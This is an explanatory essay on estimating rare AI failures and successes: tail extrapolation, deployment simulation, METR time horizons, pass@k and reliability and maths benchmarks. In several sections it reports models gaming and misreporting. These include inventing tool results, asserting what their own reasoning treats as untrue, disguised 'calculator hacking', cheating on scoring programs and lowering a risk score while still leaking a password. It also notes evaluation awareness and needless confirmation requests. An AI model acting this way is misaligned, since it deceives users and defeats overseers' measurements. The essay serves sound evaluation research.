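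In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reach 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the query is ten times rarer. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third for each further factor of ten. The riskiest query in 10,000 would therefore have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. In 100,000 queries, the developer can expect one with about a 1.7% chance of a bad answer, although no test query had more than about a 0.01% chance.

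Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours that included giving out dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for sets of up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 when predicting the chance that a behaviour would occur at least once. For comparison, they fitted a lognormal curve to all the test queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

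| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance that the behaviour occurs at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line is better because the lognormal curve depends mostly on ordinary queries. The lognormal forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and underestimates are the worse kind of error for safety.

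A factor of 50 is still a large average error, and individual errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors matter little in practice because the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny. The average absolute error was less than 2 percentage points.

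Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact piece of text, which takes little computation but misses other wordings with the same content. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for useful information. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether more than half of the answers to that query would show the behaviour.

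The developer should also look beyond the riskiest query. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad answer, even though no single query looks dangerous.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the users' queries come from the same distribution. This was true by design in most of the misuse experiments, because another language model wrote all the queries about a given topic from the same instruction. Real queries are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low.

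By the mixture argument, this can happen even when the distribution stays the same. In their example, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, so the line would describe only ordinary prompts. Ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred of them.

A curved tail also causes errors. The line is right for an exponential tail of scores, but the forecast is too low if the tail is heavier and too high if it is lighter. With only ten points, chance adds error that tends to make the forecast too high. This tendency may be one reason Jones and colleagues saw relatively few underestimates with their more uniform queries.

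Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast fits it more accurately. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The training needs examples of the rare prompts or similar ones, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of prompt that nobody has collected. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

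Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a few thousand times as many queries as they started with. They suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. The 2021 heatwave is a reason not to trust a curve that far outside its data.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a popular model can avoid much of the mismatch between test and use by testing with its users' own queries. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They take a real conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of replies that show each kind to forecast its rate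 after release.

The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the sample excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The replayed conversations also looked much less like tests than conventional tests do. On each of three measures of whether the model recognised an evaluation, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

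Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. In 13 cases, a kind of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, and deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's conventional test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

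| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
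| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for the last behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast only about three times too low. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this rule across all 20 categories, but the results did not support this prediction. The method did better in 11 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better more often where rates changed substantially, in 8 of 11 such categories.

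The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in nine of the 20 categories, and it was never too high by that much. A developer who treated the forecasts as upper limits would have been overconfident.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves users, and say they have since fixed this.

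Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and networks that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original code and records of past responses. A model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

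Researchers outside the company don't have its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations instead, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. These conversations are from 2023 and 2024, so they contain little of the tool use that is now common.

### What OpenAI's limit on new misbehaviour leaves open

Williams and colleagues also registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would reach about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's real traffic. After the release, they searched about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026 and found no new kind, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Because this evidence comes from real use rather than the simulation, it does not show that a replay before release could have ruled out new kinds of misbehaviour at that rate.

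The exact limit was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. If a single example were enough to identify a new misbehaviour, finding none in 700,000 conversations could support a limit of 1 in 233,000 by the rule of three. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would take ten examples. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A misbehaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

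The calculation assumes that the search always finds any new kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more, which sets m to 1 in the formula for silence. The evidence that the search works is limited to one case. Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and it found calculator hacking, which was new at the time. But that behaviour was fairly common, and a subtler or more deceptive one may be harder to notice. The search also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which might be harder to follow in future models.

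Even if the search was perfect, a misbehaviour just below the limit could occur more than 28,000 times in a day of a billion replies. This hardly matters for a needless request for confirmation, but the limit is far too high for a catastrophic action. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance sampling with real queries.

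That would lower the limit only for failures that existing conversations can trigger. When a new model gains an ability, such as operating a user's computer, people ask it for things they never asked of the old one, and the conversations OpenAI replays don't include those requests.

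## METR's time horizons as one number for many tasks

People ask new models to do larger jobs as well as new kinds of jobs, and a forecast of what a model can do also has a tail. The extreme in this case is a rare success, such as when an agent that usually manages an afternoon's programming finishes a week's worth. The best-known summary of this kind is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. METR reported in late 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That number is the midpoint of a curve of success rate against task length, and readers can misread it much as the manager misread the middle 80% of speed-ups.

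### How METR builds the figure

METR starts with a collection of tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are 66 single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One of the longest involves a program that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes, according to Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025).

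METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled people to do it as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average taken on a log scale, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

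The model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run commands and edit files. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

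The horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining many small jobs doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### A curve from two points

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original suite gave a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points fix the whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and in the formula the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so:

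(289/27)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4/ln 10.7 = 0.585

Making a task 10.7 times longer divides the odds of success by four. The rest follows by substitution.

| Human time for the task | Success the curve predicts |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

A model can fail tasks shorter than its horizon. On the fitted logistic curve, for example, Opus 4.5 fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. People often misread the horizon as meaning that the model can do everything shorter. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the data, encourages this misreading by describing a model's figure as "the longest task that the model can complete", although it later explains the logistic fit.

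The curve also predicts that the model will succeed at some tasks longer than its time horizon. The predicted success rate declines gradually, with no sudden drop at 4 hours 49 minutes, and is still one in three for 16-hour tasks. Someone who hears only "about five hours" may wrongly conclude that a two-day job is out of reach.

A predicted success rate of 50% could also mean either that the model has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always succeeds on half of them and never on the others. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So someone with a single two-hour task learns little from the 50%, and whether trying again would help depends on which of these groups the task is in.

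### The ends of the curve

According to the curve, Opus 4.5 reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 7 seconds. The curve is a poor guide to the model's performance on short tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the much weaker models of March 2025 already succeeded on almost 100% of the shortest tasks. If a stronger model fails 1 in 100 seven-second tasks, their length is unlikely to be the reason. The model may have put the answer in the wrong format, or the task may be broken. The formula has no term for such failures, so it treats them as an effect of length.

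The 99% point is also very sensitive to small errors in the other points, because on the log scale it lies 3.3 times as far from the 50% point as the 80% point does. If the 80% horizon were 40 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would rise from 7 seconds to 25 seconds. The predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks would change only slightly, from 33% to 30%.

The 80% horizon is uncertain by more than that. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a curve that could bend. It found that tasks hardly get more difficult for the models between about 2 and 30 human minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 lies just inside that range. Because success hardly depends on length there, a slightly lower success rate can move the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to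 just a few. A model can also go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The curve for Opus 4.5 never reaches zero, however long the task. It predicts a 10% success rate on tasks of about 200 hours and 1% on tasks of about 12,400 hours, or six years of full-time work. METR had no tasks anywhere near that long. The prediction comes entirely from the shape of the formula, like the lognormal curve's one-in-two-billion chance of a tenfold speed-up, and is equally weak evidence. A formula of this kind may be too pessimistic for short tasks, and nobody knows whether it is too pessimistic or too optimistic for very long ones.

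### How few long tasks there are

METR (2026) re-measured Opus 4.5 in January after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The 50% horizon rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes, a small change given that the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its published figures.

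Even the larger suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more. If those five were a random sample of all such tasks and a model completed every one, its true failure rate on all such tasks could still be as high as 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Likewise, a model that failed all five might still succeed on up to 45% of such tasks. Running each task six times doesn't help much, because the repeated runs only measure performance on the same five tasks, and the uncertainty is about all the others.

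To locate the point where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so there was little left to show where its success would drop. This ceiling effect has made the ranges around METR's recent estimates very wide.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
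|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

A true horizon of ten hours would fit all three intervals. The models attempted many of the same tasks, so a direct comparison between them is probably more reliable than the overlap suggests, but the individual numbers are rough. Although she works at METR, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She adds that human times are most often guesses for the longest tasks. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with this suite.

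The treatment of cheating can affect a time horizon more than sampling error does. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, rising as more of the runs in which the model had cheated were counted as successes. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and testing more tasks of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, because it comes from disagreement about what counts as a success.

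The human times are uncertain for every task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis without treating those times as exact. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks that some people failed look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by about as much as one person differs from another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

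The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one case that would bias the trend itself: if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look too short relative to the others.

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) says, citing a report in The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.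 His headline could again lead readers to the first misreading, because a model with a one-week horizon would fail about half of the week-long tasks.

### Real work is a different population of tasks

All these figures describe tasks like those in METR's suite, which METR says are unusual. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and suit a newcomer, since neither the model nor the people attempting them have any background on the project. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

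In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes more of METR's own list of differences: none of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That is too strong for the software tasks, where success falls as the time humans need rises, across a wide range, but it is a fair objection to treating the horizon as a claim about jobs.

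The choice of tasks also matters because developers train models by rewarding successes that a computer can check, so automatic scoring favours the kind of work that this training improves most. Other fields therefore need their own measurements. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though the data were often less robust. METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects a single model's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could have a horizon of a day in one occupation and a few minutes in another.

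The November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By the rule of three, finding no useful designs rules out only high success rates unless METR's researchers judged many designs.

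OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that in October its agents had a success rate on its own researchers' work of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so an average over all tasks would be a poor forecast for either type.

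The writer Ramez Naam compares these data with METR's in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the success rate to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He gets about nine minutes from similar Google data. Estimates based on METR's chart and each model's general capability score would be 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google.

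Part of that gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR times newcomers, and Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume such an expert, a task it rates at 16 minutes could take one of METR's contractors more than two and a half hours. Even after a full tenfold correction, METR's chart would still be about three times too high for OpenAI and four times too high for Google. Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons overstate how reliably agents handle real research tasks, though by how much is uncertain.

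OpenAI's agents completed about a third of the tasks that would take a person half a day or more, even though their time horizon at 80% was only about 16 minutes. That estimate comes from a logistic curve through OpenAI's two October figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a log scale. The same curve crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. Quoting only the 16-minute horizon leaves the agents' successes on long tasks in the unreported tail.

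### The argument over the 50% bar

Critics often object that a model that fails half the time hasn't mastered a task. Marcus praises the care METR took over the tasks but considers the measure flawed. He finds it odd to express a task's difficulty as human time and then rate a model by the length of the problems it gets 50% right. The objection to 50% is reasonable where mistakes do serious harm. Few companies would let a program handle customers' payments if it failed half the time. Witkin makes a related point about METR's 80% charts, where models improve at a similar rate but the tasks are much shorter.

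METR chose the 50% horizon mainly for practical reasons. To measure a 99% horizon accurately, it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 at a given length takes about 300 tasks without a failure, which is more tasks than METR's whole suite contains. The result would also depend heavily on a few bad tasks. If 1 in 50 tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the scoring program, no model could reach 99% at any length without cheating, but the 50% horizon would hardly change.

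These are good reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon, but they don't make the 50% horizon a substitute for it. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. OpenAI's data suggest that this may not hold for real work. In March, its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting the curve to both months gives this:

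| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter. Each curve is based on only two points, both below 50%, so the 80% figures are extrapolations and are as suspect as the seven-second figure for Opus 4.5. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, Naam used more of the data and reached a similar conclusion, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

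No single success threshold would suit everyone, because the consequences of failure vary. Suppose a programmer can delegate a task that would take 289 minutes by hand and check the result in 30. At a 50% success rate, each attempt takes 30 minutes of checking and saves 289 minutes half the time, for an average gain of nearly two hours. The same success rate is useless if checking takes as long as doing the work, or if a mistake does damage before anyone notices it.

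For someone worried about misuse, a 50% success threshold is too high. An attacker who can try many targets may need only one success, so a model that completes 5% of very long hacking tasks could be dangerous on tasks well beyond its 50% horizon. Critics who want a higher threshold are concerned with reliability, but raising it would shorten the reported time horizon and leave out more of the rare successes that matter for security.

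### Which claims about long tasks a horizon supports

A horizon supports claims about success rates near the middle of the curve, on tasks like those in the suite. METR's data support the claim that Opus 4.5 completed about half of well-specified software tasks that take a skilled newcomer around five hours, give or take a factor of four. They also support the claim that horizons on such tasks have doubled every few months, since most of the errors in the individual figures have little effect on the estimated growth rate.

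To show that a model can sometimes do much longer tasks, one properly checked success on a 16-hour task is enough, without the curve. METR publishes its raw data, so a reader can look for one. The success must not come from cheating, which was the main difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A claim that a model can't do long tasks needs far more evidence than a time horizon provides. To rule out a success rate above 10% on week-long tasks with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to draw 29 such tasks at random from the relevant kind of work and see the model fail all of them, even with suitable tools and enough time. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were longer than two working days.

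## Repeated attempts and the difference between succeeding once and every time

A 50% success rate, as used in METR's time horizons, can describe two very different AI models. The first has an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, while the second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With ten attempts at each task, the first model succeeds at least once on 99.9% of tasks and every time on 0.1%. The second scores 50% on both measures.

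Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when every task has the same p. The more p varies across tasks, the closer the two scores are.

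Real models usually fall between these extremes. GPT-5 always solves about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of solving each task in this last group on every attempt, its pass@10 would be about 67% and its pass^10 about 33%.

A programmer who can test ten attempts and keep one that works needs a high pass@10, but a company whose software issues refunds unsupervised needs a high pass^10 or a stricter measure.

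Running each task twice is enough to tell the two invented models apart. Pass^2, the average of p² over the tasks, equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of the success rates. The coin-flip model therefore succeeds twice in a row on 25% of tasks and the all-or-nothing model on 50%. A developer who runs every task only once can't estimate this variance.

### Easy questions that a model should always get right

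*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, tests how consistently models answer easy questions. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each prompt from each of 18 models.

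A family counts towards the strict score, a version of pass^4, only if every sampled attempt in it is right, and towards the lenient score, a version of pass@4, if at least one is. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best strict score, 92.4%, and a lenient score of 100%. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but on average they got at least one answer wrong in 14% of families. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

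A strict score of 92.4% means Astra failed about 10 of the 136 families. If the families were a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. The lenient score was perfect, but by the rule of three, Astra could still fail every attempt on up to 2.2% of such families.

The gap between the scores can arise in two ways. A model may answer the same prompt correctly on most attempts and fail once, or it may always solve three prompts in a family and always fail the fourth. Telling these causes apart requires comparing repeated answers to the same prompt.

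Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these tasks than with text and symbols.

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had already caused failures, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Each family started from a seed prompt that five models answered four times each, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. Reviewers also kept only seeds on which a failure would look absurd. A prompt that every model answers correctly 99% of the time has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in 20 answers, so some seeds may have passed the filter by luck. Still, the failure rate is probably lower on easy questions that weren't selected this way.

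Google ranked its own models against its competitors'. A rival's model came first, which makes deliberate favouritism less likely, but the selection of seeds could still affect the ranking. Two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI filtered the seeds. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this filter could put Google and Anthropic at a disadvantage. Google has published about 20% of the prompts, so outsiders can't check the rest.

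Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Any questions Google adds this way will also over-represent failures. That suits an exam meant to find weaknesses, but its scores will remain poor estimates of how often models fail in everyday use.

### Agents that repeat the same job

Kelly and colleagues tested single answers, but an agent takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task they used from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and combining several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change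 bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and data. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task, and the researchers used a language model to check for broken rules. They calculated twelve metrics from these runs.

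| Property | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, a similar mix of actions, a similar order of actions and a similar cost |
| Robustness | How much success drops when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
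| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rules, and how serious its violations are |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to comparing pass@k with pass^k. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails. With only five runs, the coin-flip model would score about 0.2 on average, because a fair coin sometimes gives four or five identical results.

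An agent that fails every task also has an outcome consistency of 1, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy. But accuracy still affects the range of possible scores. An agent with an average success rate of 95% scores at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed, while one with an average of 50% can score anything from 0 to 1.

The main finding of Rabanser and colleagues is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but many did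 worse when only the wording of the task changed. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that the gap between pass@k and pass^k was substantial for every model.

The overall reliability score is weaker evidence about whether an agent succeeds every time than its name suggests. It weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and outcome consistency is a third of the consistency score, so it makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent also loses marks for reaching the right result by a different route each time, and that variation matters to an auditor but perhaps not to a customer. The outcome consistency results alone are better evidence that models that can solve a task often don't solve it every time.

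Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because violations are rare and can do extreme harm. If they had averaged it with the other properties, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could have scored well. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

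The study covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. Five runs per task are also far too few to reveal failure rates below one in a thousand.

### Open problems where one success is enough

A single correct proof settles a mathematical question, however many attempts failed before it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, turns 68 of Paul Erdős's open problems into a benchmark for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom, a mathematician, chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

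Five models had a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the others solved none. Across all attempts, Astra reportedly solved five. Models typically fail on these problems, so a report of the middle 80% of outcomes would contain only failures and leave out the two proofs, which are the most important finding.

Astra's two successes show that it can sometimes solve such problems, but not how often. If the 68 problems are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.4% to 10%. The other models' scores of zero are only weak evidence that they can't solve such problems, because a model with a true success rate of 3% would have a 13% chance of solving none of the 68.

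Astra's 66 failures also don't show that those problems were out of reach. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October. Astra had failed to solve at least 15 of these within the fixed budget.

The fixed list of problems addresses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In August OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from Astra. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Estimating how often Astra produces such results requires knowing how many problems it tried.

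Mathematicians had already begun to collect this missing information. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which in January 2026 showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, mostly on easier problems. Someone who followed only the announcements would have guessed a much higher rate.

When a rare attempt succeeds, Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must confirm that this statement correctly expresses the original conjecture. An error in translation may make the problem much easier. thezvi writes that the existence of Lean proofs for OpenAI's results doesn't guarantee that they prove what OpenAI claims.

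Someone must also search the literature to check that the solution is new. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports several cases in which AI systems "solved" a problem listed as open and someone later found the solution already in print. Such a proof may be correct, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can do original mathematics. Tao also warns that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it.

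Adamczewski and Bloom can control the budget and exclude human help, but they acknowledge that a benchmark can't remove the problem of earlier solutions. It can be hard to judge whether a model has copied an argument, adapted one or found something new.

Accurate checking matters more as successes become rarer. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, and a checker wrongly accepts one incorrect proof in 10,000. The checker will accept about 100 incorrect proofs for every correct one, even though its error rate would look excellent on ordinary work.

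### What more attempts gain

If one success is enough, a weak model may become useful by trying many times. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each task and measured the share solved at least once. The first two columns of results below come from those experiments. The last shows the expected result if every task had the model's average success rate.

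| Model and tasks | One attempt | Many attempts | Many attempts with equally hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% after 250 | Almost 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 | 86% |
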